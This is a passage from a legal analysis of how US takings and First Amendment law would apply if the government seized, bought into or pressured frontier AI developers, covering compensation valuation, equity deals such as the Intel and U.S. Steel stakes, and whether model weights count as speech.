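The 2024 TikTok law instead forced a sale to an approved buyer, and the government took no shares. TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, claimed that this was a taking. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in December 2024, reasoning that ByteDance could still sell the business and so had not lost all its value. The company argued that China's export controls made a sale impractical, but the court held that the American law had not caused that problem. The Supreme Court then reviewed only the free speech question.

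Marien, who wrote before that ruling, also thought the TikTok law was not a taking. The government has long forced monopolies to sell businesses, and he saw the law as little more than an elaborate import ban. He argues that a company with foreign ties should expect national security rules, even a total ban. He extends this to any American company that does business abroad, which would cover practically every frontier developer. That extension is too broad, because a company that sells software in France has no particular reason to expect the US government to shut it down.

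*TikTok* suggests that the example company's shareholders would have a weak takings claim if Congress ordered them to sell to any qualified American buyer, because they could collect the sale price. Their claim would be strong if the law fixed a low price and allowed them to sell only to the Treasury or a company it had chosen.

### The six measures

If the government orders a company to supply a model and pays a fair price, the company probably has no claim for further compensation. *Horne* treats a demand for goods as an appropriation, so a price far below the market would give the company a claim for the difference. The company's other customers would probably get no compensation if the order kept the company from serving them. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year, and a customer lost a valuable contract.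 The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it.

An order to retrain a model mainly raises questions about speech and labor, although the company could claim payment for any new model it had to hand over.

*Omnia* also makes it hard to call exclusion from federal business a taking. If the government barred its contractors from dealing with the example company, the company might lose the cloud services it depends on, but the government would not acquire them. The company would have to rely on free speech and due process claims like those Anthropic brought. Control that the government obtains by agreement is usually not a taking either, though an owner who agreed because of an unlawful threat may have a claim.

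| Measure | Is it a taking? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing and operating the business | Clearly | The government has possession and control, even if the managers stay |
| Copying or requisitioning the weights | Arguably, and more likely than not | The company keeps its file but loses the right to exclude the government |
| Ordering the company to supply or alter a model | Probably not, if the price is fair | The government pays for what it receives |
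| Taking shares | Clearly for existing shares; arguably for new shares issued as a "tax" | The owners lose value and votes to the government |
| Obtaining control by agreement | Probably not | The owners consented, unless officials coerced them |
| Excluding the company from federal business | Probably not | A supplier has no property right in future contracts |

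## What the owners of a seized company would be paid

When the government takes a company, it owes the owners the company's fair market value on the date of the taking. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court described market value as what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. The payment should leave the owners neither better nor worse off than they were before the taking.

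Judges base the payment on what the owners lost, even if the government gained more or less. Justice Frankfurter explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that owners can claim only the kind of value that could pass to another buyer. The Pentagon's need for a model without usage limits therefore adds nothing to the price. The owners' own attachments also add nothing, so the example company's managers, who refused the military on principle, would get no money for having to give up that principle.

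### Value the owners cannot claim

The land in *Miller* lay in northern California, on a possible new route for a railroad that the government had to move because of a dam. Congress gave the project final authorization in August 1937. By the time the government took the land in December 1938, a settlement called Boomtown had grown up there. The Court held that the owners could not claim any increase in the land's value after August 1937 that came from the likelihood that the government would buy it.

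*Miller* dealt with one planned project, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Cors* (1949) extended the idea to a whole market. Cors bought a Coast Guard tug for $2,875 in March 1942 and spent about $5,700 on repairs. The government requisitioned it that October and offered $9,000. The Court of Claims valued the tug at $15,500 and attributed $5,000 of that to busy wartime harbors and the government's own need for vessels. Justice Douglas wrote that the government should not have to pay for an increase caused by its own emergency demand, and called that increase "a hold-up value". Owners still keep the benefit of a general rise in prices.

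The two kinds of increase are hard to separate in practice. When the tug case went back to the Court of Claims, the majority apparently deducted nothing. Chief Judge Jones dissented in part in *Cors v. United States*, objecting that deducting nothing was no more justified than deducting the whole increase.

For an AI company, the deduction would probably be small because most demand comes from commercial customers. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The deduction would be larger if the government had already seized several other developers, because the resulting shortage would raise the price of the rest.

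Owners also cannot claim separately for the profits they hope to make if, say, their next model can do most office work, because the share price already includes what investors will pay for that chance. Owners who think investors are too pessimistic would need solid evidence that a buyer would have paid more.

### What the leading developers are worth

Anthropic is the easiest developer to value because its shares now trade publicly. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it and some existing stockholders had sold about $119.5 billion of stock at $83 a share. That price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). OpenAI is still private, but its latest funding round reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Google DeepMind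 belongs to Alphabet and has no share price of its own, so a court would have to rely on appraisers.

Even for a publicly traded company, the price would depend heavily on the date of the seizure. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's shares rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 in the week before December 1. That increase raised the company's value from about $1.5 trillion to about $2 trillion, so waiting a week would have cost the government around $500 billion more.

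Fixing a company's value on a single day can cost its owners a lot in a growing industry. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If the government had taken it then, the owners would have missed a gain of more than $400 billion by November, even excluding the money the company raised in share sales. Six months' interest at 4% a year would have paid them about $19 billion. If Anthropic had collapsed instead, the government would have borne the loss.

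### The price of the example company

The example company's shares don't trade publicly, so if the government took all of them, there would be no public price on which to base compensation. Even with a public price, Frankfurter wrote, compensation rests on "a guess, as well informed as possible".

The government's experts would say that $500 billion is too high. Investors in the last round bought a small number of new shares, and the $500 billion figure assumes that every other share is worth the same. But the newest investors' shares often come with a right to be repaid first if the company fails, and employees' shares don't. The experts would also argue that buyers pay less for shares they can't easily resell, and less again for a company that may soon face strict regulation. If the judge took off $60 billion because the shares are hard to resell and $40 billion for the risk of regulation,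 the valuation would fall to $400 billion.

Shareholders can reasonably answer that a buyer of the entire company could list it on a stock exchange, so the difficulty of reselling a small stake shouldn't matter much. Scarce private shares can also sell for more than the official price. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that thinly traded Anthropic stock implied a value of $1.2 trillion in July 2026, well above the May figure, although hardly anyone was willing to sell. Porcaro also expects shareholders to argue that an acquirer would pay a premium. A 20% premium for control would make the example company worth $600 billion, so competent experts on opposite sides could differ by $200 billion.

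If the judge settles on $400 billion and the government pays three years after the seizure, it also owes interest for the delay. Simple interest at 4% a year comes to $48 billion, for a total of $448 billion. Compounding the interest each year would add about $2 billion. The rate matters more, since the 6% that the trial court used in *Kimball Laundry* would bring the total to $472 billion.

The government would owe much less if it took only a copy of the weights and kept it secret. The company would still have its business, so a judge would probably try to estimate the license fee a willing customer would have paid. The example company doesn't license copies, but the prices competitors charge the Pentagon would be some evidence of that fee. Those prices may be closer to hundreds of millions of dollars than to hundreds of billions.

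The government might instead take over the company's contracts for computing power. During the First World War, it took over a customer's contract for an unfinished ship and got the ship for well below the market price. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924) that the government owed the customer the value of its contract rights at the time of the taking. A developer that signed long leases before a chip shortage could therefore claim the value of its low rents.

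### Six months of control

A government that runs a company temporarily owes its owners roughly what a tenant would have paid in rent. The main case concerns a family laundry in Omaha, which the army took over in November 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes. The army kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who ran the company stayed as manager. The company had no other plant, so it could not serve its regular customers until the army left in March 1946.

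A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. The brothers also wanted payment for the loss of their customers, who had gone elsewhere. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government must also pay for the use of the customer base if the company could prove that it had a market value. Courts don't usually award this when the government takes a building, because the owner can move the business, but the laundry could only wait for the army to leave. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the army had never used the customer lists and had no use for them, but the majority based compensation on what the owner had lost.

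If the government held an AI company's offices, models and computing contracts, the company would find it at least as hard to carry on its business elsewhere as the laundry did. The ruling also helps developers that lose money, because Frankfurter wrote that a customer base can have value even in an unprofitable business, and that gross income may be relevant evidence of that value.

Owners may also be left with losses from the period of government control. The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 while the government controlled its mines in 1943. The Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, about 6% of the loss, because it held the government responsible only for the cost of a wage increase that a federal board had recommended. Pewee did not appeal the denial of the rest.

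The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on a rule. Justice Black and three others thought that a government that runs a business is entitled to the profits and must bear the losses. Justice Reed, the fifth vote, thought the government should pay only for losses it causes, since an owner who would have lost the money anyway is no worse off. The four dissenters would have given Pewee nothing.

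*Midwest Motor Express v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* describes how officials combined these elements in a trucking company's claim from the same war. A federal commission started from a net rental value of $44,054.34, subtracted $21,012.57 of profit that the government had left with the business, and added interest at 4% a year from September 1945. The company received $29,324.74 in 1952.

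Suppose the government runs the example company for six months. The Omaha jury awarded rent equal to between 11% and 16% of the experts' estimates of the plant's value, but that rent also had to cover taxes, insurance and depreciation. If a judge set the example company's rent at 10% of its $400 billion value a year, the government would owe $20 billion for the six months. If the business earned $3 billion in that time and the government left the money in the company's accounts, the award would fall to $17 billion.

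If the business instead lost $3 billion, including $1 billion because officials diverted computers from paying customers to the military, the owners would seek compensation for losses on top of the rent. They would recover all $3 billion under Black's approach but only $1 billion under Reed's. The government would also dispute the rent, because few tenants would pay $20 billion to run a money-losing business for six months.

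The owners could lose much more than they are paid. Researchers might leave and competitors might release better models, so that a company worth $400 billion when seized is worth only $300 billion when the government returns it. In *Kimball Laundry* the Court refused to award the difference between those two values and limited payment to the value of temporary control. The owners would therefore receive about $20 billion after a loss of $100 billion. They could try to claim the difference as damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. That argument is plausible if government officers let the weights leak, but weaker if researchers chose to resign.

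Taking control of the company for six months could therefore cost the government less than a twentieth of the full price, and six months is long enough to copy everything the company has.

### A company that was already failing

In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) was close to bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion and demanded 79.9% of its equity in return. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Starr International Company v. US* (2017).

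In the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015), the trial judge held that the Federal Reserve Act did not let the bank take equity in AIG. The judge called the acquisition an illegal exaction, meaning that officials had demanded property without the legal power to do so. But Starr received nothing, because the court found that the shareholders had suffered no economic loss. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, explains that AIG would have declared bankruptcy without the loan.

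Starr then lost its legal victory on appeal. In *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit held that shareholders had no standing to challenge the acquisition because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had already declined to sue. The court therefore did not decide whether the acquisition was lawful or whether zero was the right award.

The ruling on standing could also hurt shareholders of a healthy AI company. If the government makes a company issue new stock, as Senator Sanders's bill would, officials could cite the ruling to argue that only the company may sue.

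The ruling on damages in the AIG case should not hurt the owners. It depended on what would have happened to AIG if the government had done nothing. The example company has not asked for a rescue, and without the seizure it would still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some AI companies could come to resemble AIG because they depend on investors to cover their losses. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, though their accounts are not fully comparable. If a developer failed to raise money and had a few weeks of cash left, the government could offer a loan in exchange for most of its stock and argue that the shareholders had lost nothing. Schneier and Sanders want the government to wait for roughly this moment. The government's argument would be much weaker if officials had caused the cash shortage, for instance by unlawfully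 telling cloud companies to cut the developer off.

### Who receives the money

If the government takes a company's shares, it pays the shareholders, and the company it now owns still owes its lenders. If the government takes the company's assets instead, it pays the company, and lenders with a claim on those assets get their money before the shareholders do.

How shareholders split the payment depends on its size. Suppose investors put $80 billion into the example company for preferred stock, which lets them either get that money back first or convert to common stock and share equally with everyone else. At a valuation of $400 billion, they would convert. If a court valued the company at only $60 billion, they would take all of it, and the employees' common stock would be worth nothing.

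Employees with options would claim the difference between a share's value and the price at which they can buy it. An engineer who can buy at $40 would claim $60 a share if the court valued each share at $100. Employees whose options depend on working for another two years have a weaker claim, because the government would argue that they had only hoped to earn the options.

People and organizations that hold control without a financial stake may receive very little. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI would receive the value of its stock, but probably nothing for losing its say over OpenAI's mission, because it could not have sold that say. The trust and the co-founders' company that control Anthropic could receive even less, because their special voting stock has no economic rights. The co-founders' voting majority comes from a single share, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form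 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

This is why taking only the controlling shares could save the government so much. Its lawyers would argue that stock that can never pay a dividend is worth almost nothing. The founders would reply that someone would pay billions for a majority of the votes in a $1.5 trillion company, though that argument depends on whether they could have sold that stock at all. Anthropic's other investors would keep their stock, which might be worth much less with the government in charge. Under *Miller*, owners who lose part of their property to the government can claim for damage to the rest, but these investors would not have owned the shares it took.

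### When they receive it, and from what fund

In some cases the government pays an estimate at the start. In *Miller*, it deposited $2,550 with the court as its estimate for one plot, and the three co-owners each drew $850. The jury later valued the land at less, and the owners had to repay the difference with interest. That procedure applies to land, so for a company Congress would have to create something similar, or the owners would have to sue and wait.

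An early deposit gets money to the owners sooner and reduces the interest the government owes. If the government deposited $250 billion when it seized the example company, and the judge later set the payment at $400 billion, interest would run only on the missing $150 billion. Over three years, the interest would be $18 billion instead of $48 billion. But if the judge set the payment below $250 billion, employees who had spent their share of the deposit could struggle to repay the excess.

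Congress has to appropriate the money for a planned purchase of a company, but if the owners win compensation in court, the Treasury can pay them from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that Congress created in 1956 and that now has no upper limit. In principle, a president could seize the example company and lose the compensation case, and the Treasury could pay the $448 billion without a new vote in Congress.

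In the steel case, Justice Douglas argued that a seizure needs Congress's authorization because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it. The fund, which did not exist then, weakens that argument. But it has never paid a judgment anywhere near this size, and Congress would have three years to change the rules before payment was due.

### Threats before a seizure

An official who plans to buy a company has a reason to talk its price down first. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), a case about land that the government wanted to flood for a dam, the Supreme Court held that courts must ignore any fall in value that the expected taking causes once the government is committed to the project. If the defense secretary's threat to seize the example company lowered its value from $500 billion to $350 billion, and officers seized it a month later, the shareholders could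 still base their claim on $500 billion.

Measures that lower the price but have another stated purpose are harder to deal with. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Semafor reported that the conflict complicated the sale because a key product was off the market. Anthropic later warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). If the government had then seized the company, government lawyers would have argued that the export controls were ordinary regulation and that the owners had to accept the market price as it stood.

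The owners would need to show that officials had already committed to a takeover when they imposed the controls. In *Miller* the date of that commitment was easy to find, because Congress had authorized the project in a public law. If a president planned a takeover in private, there would be no such public record, and the owners would have to look for the date in internal messages that the government might claim are secret.

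They would also have to prove how much the measures had cost them. Anthropic sold its shares in November for more than the $70 to $78 it had estimated the day before setting the price, so hostility from Washington had not deterred investors. But the resulting $1.5 trillion valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes, and it would be very hard to separate the effect of the government's actions from that of ordinary caution about AI stocks.

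## Equity stakes and control obtained by agreement

An owner who agrees to a deal has usually suffered no taking. The landlord in *Loretto* had no choice about the cable equipment on her roof, but the electric companies in *FCC v. Florida Power* (1987) had chosen to rent space on their poles to cable operators. When a federal agency cut the rent, the Supreme Court found no occupation of the companies' property, because nobody had made them accept the cables. A company that sells stock to the government is in much the same position, even if it later regrets the price.

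### The golden share and the Intel stake

The Trump administration's deal with U.S. Steel gave the government considerable control for no money. Japan's Nippon Steel offered to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023, and President Biden blocked the sale on national security grounds. President Trump approved it in June 2025 after the companies gave the government a "golden share", a security that carries control rights but no economic value. According to a comment in the Harvard Law Review, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the share lets the government appoint one independent director and veto plans to move the headquarters, transfer jobs abroad, buy competitors, close plants or cut the $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest. The share never expires. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to close a steelworks in Granite City, Illinois,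 which would have eliminated 800 jobs. The administration vetoed the closure, and the company obeyed.

A similar share in the example company might let officials veto the release of a model or a move of its research abroad. It would not let them order engineers to build a military model, since a veto can only block the company's actions. But officials could offer to allow a release the company badly wanted in exchange for it dropping its usage limits.

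The Intel deal gave the government a large financial stake and very little control. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to acquire 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. Klaassen notes that much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants that Intel had already been promised but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. Another $3.2 billion came from a Pentagon chip program. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the government has no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. About a third of the shares are in escrow until Intel meets milestones in the Pentagon program. By July 2026 the whole stake was worth $42 billion.

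The figure of 40 companies that Klaassen and others repeated in November comes from Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (2026). The government does not yet own part of all 40, because Cato's *Government Ownership Dashboard* also counts the golden share, pending deals, and unexercised warrants, which are rights to buy stock later. Most of the stakes are small by the standards of AI companies. In July, Roytburg put the total investment at $26.7 billion across 30 deals, which would buy about 5% of the example company.

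### The talks with AI developers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the federal government take a stake in AI companies, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. By June 2026, senior officials were discussing a plan for developers to give up shares voluntarily, with returns that might go to American households. Anthropic was not part of those talks. On June 5, Trump confirmed that he wanted the government to acquire "pieces" of the largest companies and announced a meeting with their leaders. The leaders learned of the meeting from his remarks to reporters, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*.

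In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its stock. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the conversations as very preliminary and said the goal was for other labs to give a similar share. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation at the time and would be worth $62.5 billion at its latest valuation. No deal appears to have followed.

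Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* points out that the offer came days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The delay can't be the origin of the idea, which Altman had already been promoting for more than a year. But the timing looks suspicious, and the delay may have made the company more generous.

A willing donor would still have needed a legal way to hand over the stock, and NOTUS's sources said the mechanism was unclear. An existing law, 31 U.S.C. 3113, lets the Treasury accept donated stock if it sells the stock and uses the proceeds to reduce the public debt. That law would not allow a permanent fund that pays dividends to households, so Congress would probably have to pass a new one.

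The government can also gain influence by agreement without owning anything. In August the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed a plan for vetting frontier models before release. Companies may choose whether to take part, but the White House would not publish the terms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders who cannot read an agreement will struggle to tell whether it is lawful or how voluntary it is.

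### When agreement is coercion

A company that wants to undo a deal with the government can plead duress, but courts rarely accept the argument. The company must show that it accepted the terms involuntarily, that it had no reasonable alternative, and that the government's wrongful conduct put it in that position. Hard bargaining does not count as duress, nor does a threat to do something the government has a right to do, such as buying from a competitor.

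Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* argues that the Intel stake was a taking even though the company signed the deal. About two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government then bought the shares for $1.9 billion less than their market price, using money it had already promised Intel. The pressure was real, and the argument about the money is partly right. But Intel had to meet conditions to collect the promised money. In exchange for the stock, the government also gave up its rights to recover $2.2 billion it had already paid Intel and to share in the profits from that money. A judge could reasonably see this as an unattractive bargain rather than a taking.

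The example company would be in a stronger position if it refused the deal and sued over the demand. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government generally may not make someone give up a constitutional right to get a benefit, even one it could have withheld altogether. The Supreme Court has worked out the rules for property in four cases about building permits:

- In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission demanded a public path across their land, on the ground that the house would block the view from the road. The Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit, and a path along the beach did nothing for the view from the road.
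- In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city in Oregon would let a store expand only if its owner gave up about a tenth of her land for flood control and a bicycle path. The Court added that a condition must be roughly proportional to the effects of the project.
- In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a landowner refused to pay for work on public wetlands miles away and lost his permit. The Court applied the same test to demands for money, and to permits that officials refuse because the owner won't agree.
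- In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a man had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put a prefabricated home on his land. The Court held unanimously that such conditions get no exemption because a legislature wrote them.

Suppose Congress required a license to release a frontier model, and the licensing agency demanded 10% of the example company's stock in return. The stock would be worth $50 billion, but owning it would not make the model any safer, so the demand would probably fail the *Nollan* test. A veto limited to dangerous releases would be more closely related to safety. It would be hard to call a permanent right to choose directors proportional to the release of one model.

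A court might not apply this test, though. The Supreme Court developed it for land, where owners who need permits are especially vulnerable, and has not clearly extended it to company stock. The Court used a looser test in *Monsanto*, the pesticide case, so the company would have to rely on *Horne*, the raisin case.

### Bargaining over speech

The leading case on speech is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because it made the groups state the government's view as their own. The government may define what its money pays for, but may not "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself".

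Under that rule, the Pentagon could offer the example company a contract for a model without usage limits and withdraw the offer if the company refused. It could not make the same contract depend on the company's support for the administration's AI policy. A demand that the company also remove the limits from the model it sells to the public falls between these two cases, because the government would be trying to change a product it isn't buying, but the company would still have to show that the limits are a form of expression.

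The government replies that it may bargain like any other customer. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government may decide whom to deal with and on what terms. Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), which filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, conceded that the Pentagon could consider the ethical limits a vendor sets and end the vendor's contract over them. But it objected to the loss of unrelated federal business, much as Anthropic did in its retaliation claim.

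This reply is convincing when officials threaten only to stop buying, but much weaker when they use powers that no customer has, such as blocking exports, delaying a merger or holding up a new model until the company hands over stock. If the example company gave the government shares to get an export ban lifted, a court should ask whether the ban had a lawful purpose of its own. The company would still have to prove that the ban was tied to the shares, which would be hard because a careful official would not put that in writing.

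### Whether a statute authorized the stakes

Consent can prevent a taking, but it does not give an agency powers that Congress withheld. AIG's board approved the government's acquisition of its stock, but the trial judge still found the acquisition unlawful. An appeals court later set aside that ruling.

U.S. Steel's golden share has the best legal basis of the deals described here. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the government "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to deal with a security threat from a foreign acquisition. The Harvard Law Review comment argues that the share is legally solid and stresses that the government can get one only with the company's consent. The bargain was less free than that suggests, because the statute also lets officials "impose" conditions and U.S. Steel had said it needed the sale to maintain its operations.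 But Section 721 applies only to deals with a foreign buyer or investor, so the example company could avoid a golden share by turning down foreign money.

The Intel stake is harder to justify. According to Roytburg, only one of the agencies with stakes, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear statutory authority to own equity, and Congress designed that authority for investments abroad. Techdirt argues that Congress passed the CHIPS Act to support private chip companies, not to buy them. The government can answer that the act gives the Commerce Department wide discretion over the terms of its awards. Interpreting that discretion to cover buying stock is strained but not absurd.

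Taking control of a company would require clearer legal authority than taking a minority stake. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 allows an agency to create or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. A president who negotiated for 51% of the example company would have to explain why this rule did not apply. Congress could also authorize the acquisition. Cato Institute (2026) reports that some Republicans in Congress have moved to write federal equity stakes into law.

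Legally doubtful deals can survive for years because few people are both able and willing to challenge them in court. The company agreed to the deal and has reason to avoid a dispute with the government, now a powerful shareholder. Under the rule from the AIG case, the claim belongs to the company, not to its other shareholders. Taxpayers generally have no standing to challenge federal spending, and neither do individual members of Congress who think the president ignored a statute. A competitor has the best chance if it can show that it lost business because of the deal, but it may not want to sue a government whose contracts or approvals it needs.

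Congress can investigate a deal without having standing to sue. Hearings cannot cancel the deal, but they can embarrass an administration into changing it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to the commerce secretary to question the Intel investment, and that Democrats could hold hearings and subpoena witnesses if they won either chamber.

### When the Constitution binds the company

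The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a private AI company can refuse to discuss a subject or close a user's account because of the user's opinions. That could change if the government controlled the company. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the artist Michael Lebron had arranged to rent a billboard in New York's Penn Station for a work attacking the Coors brewing family's politics. Amtrak, the passenger railroad, rejected the work as political. The law that created Amtrak said it was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that Congress could not settle whether the First Amendment applied to Amtrak by including that statement in the law.

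The Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because Congress created it by special law to serve governmental goals and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. No deal described here comes close to meeting those conditions. The government appoints one director at U.S. Steel and none at Intel, and a 5% stake in OpenAI would not give it a majority. A law forcing developers to issue half their stock to the Treasury would come closer, but those companies would still have started as private businesses.

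Even full control may not make a company part of the government if that control is temporary. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that the mortgage company had not become part of the government, although a federal agency had been running it since 2008, because the agency's control was not permanent. The example company would most clearly become part of the government if a statute turned it into a federal corporation and let the president appoint most of its board indefinitely. If the government bought 51% of the stock instead, the company could argue that Congress never created it. A judge might reject that argument if a statute had made federal control permanent.

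If the example company met the *Lebron* test, users could challenge some of its model's refusals. The company would probably violate the First Amendment if its model wrote speeches praising the president but refused to write critical ones, because the government may not favor one viewpoint when it offers the public a service for expressing their own views. The government would reply that the model's answers are government speech, and that the government may choose its own message. That defense is stronger for a federal chatbot that explains tax rules than for a general assistant that millions of people use to write their own letters and essays.

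Refusals that do not depend on the user's viewpoint would be much safer. After the Supreme Court sent Lebron's case back, the appeals court let Amtrak keep its ban on political advertising because the ban applied to every side. A federal model could likewise decline to help anyone build a weapon, and could perhaps avoid election campaigns altogether.

Users would also gain protection for what they type. The company could not close a user's account for criticism of the government, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would apply if its staff read private conversations to look for crimes. But the company would probably lose the right to challenge a federal order as compelled speech, because it would be part of the government that gave the order.

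A government that wants to influence what a model tells people therefore has a reason to avoid taking formal control. If it owned 5% of the example company and officials privately asked for softer answers about the president, the company would still be private. A user who objected would have to prove that officials had forced or strongly encouraged the change. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled against people who said that federal pressure had led social media companies to remove their posts, because they could not trace the removals to the officials they sued.

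## Whether the First Amendment protects model weights and training choices

An AI company that stays in private hands can object that a federal order violates its freedom of speech. The strength of the objection depends on what the order covers, because courts may treat four aspects of a frontier model differently: the source code used to train and run the model; the weights that training produces; the developer's choices about how the model should behave, including which requests it should decline; and the model's outputs, such as text, images or commands to other software.

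The government may regulate even protected speech if it has a good enough reason. When it restricts or compels speech because of the content, judges normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The government usually loses under this test. When a rule has another purpose and affects speech only incidentally, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. The government often wins these cases.

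### Source code

In the 1990s the government controlled the export of encryption software much as it controlled weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and a paper about it. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department refused permission for both. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

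The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the dispute ended before the full court ruled. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, but other judges have adopted much of its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on a website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

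In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not any idea it conveyed. *Governing AI R&D* finds that courts have often upheld rules on software for similar reasons. In 2008, for instance, a federal judge let prosecutors proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software.

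The example company's training code would probably count as speech under these cases. Courts would still apply only intermediate scrutiny to an order that regulated the code because of what it can build.

### Weights

No person writes a model's weights or can read them the way a programmer reads code. Even a skilled engineer has to run the model or analyze it with special tools to tell what they do. Rozenshtein concludes that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine, not as a way for people to exchange ideas. *Governing AI R&D* agrees and compares weights to object code, which the *Bernstein* panel declined to include in its ruling.

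Others take the opposite view. In 2024 the Commerce Department collected comments on models whose weights anyone can download. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told the department that its policies might have to be narrower to satisfy the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, also argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

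One argument for protecting model weights is that they resemble music files, which are also lists of numbers that only a machine can use. A ban on recordings of a protest song would still plainly violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. The government could not ban a video game just because players never read its object code, and a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all. But most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights. The music comparison is also imperfect, because a recording reproduces something a person composed, while a model uses its weights to generate answers that nobody has written.

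Scientists also learn from published weights, much as they learn from published data, but people can learn from almost any object. Orin Kerr, a law professor whom Rozenshtein quotes, argues that a padlock isn't speech even though taking one apart may be the best way to find out how it works.

The case against protecting weights themselves seems stronger, though no appeals court appears to have decided the issue. A judge could also avoid deciding it, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* when it assumed that the First Amendment applied to the forced sale of the app and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

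### The choices a developer makes in training

A developer has a better speech claim for its decisions about what a model will and won't say. The Supreme Court has held several times that choosing and arranging other people's speech is a form of expression. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the veterans who ran Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade refused to let a gay rights group march behind its own banner. State courts applied an anti-discrimination law and ordered the veterans to admit the group. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the choice of marchers shapes what a parade expresses even if the organizers have no single clear message.

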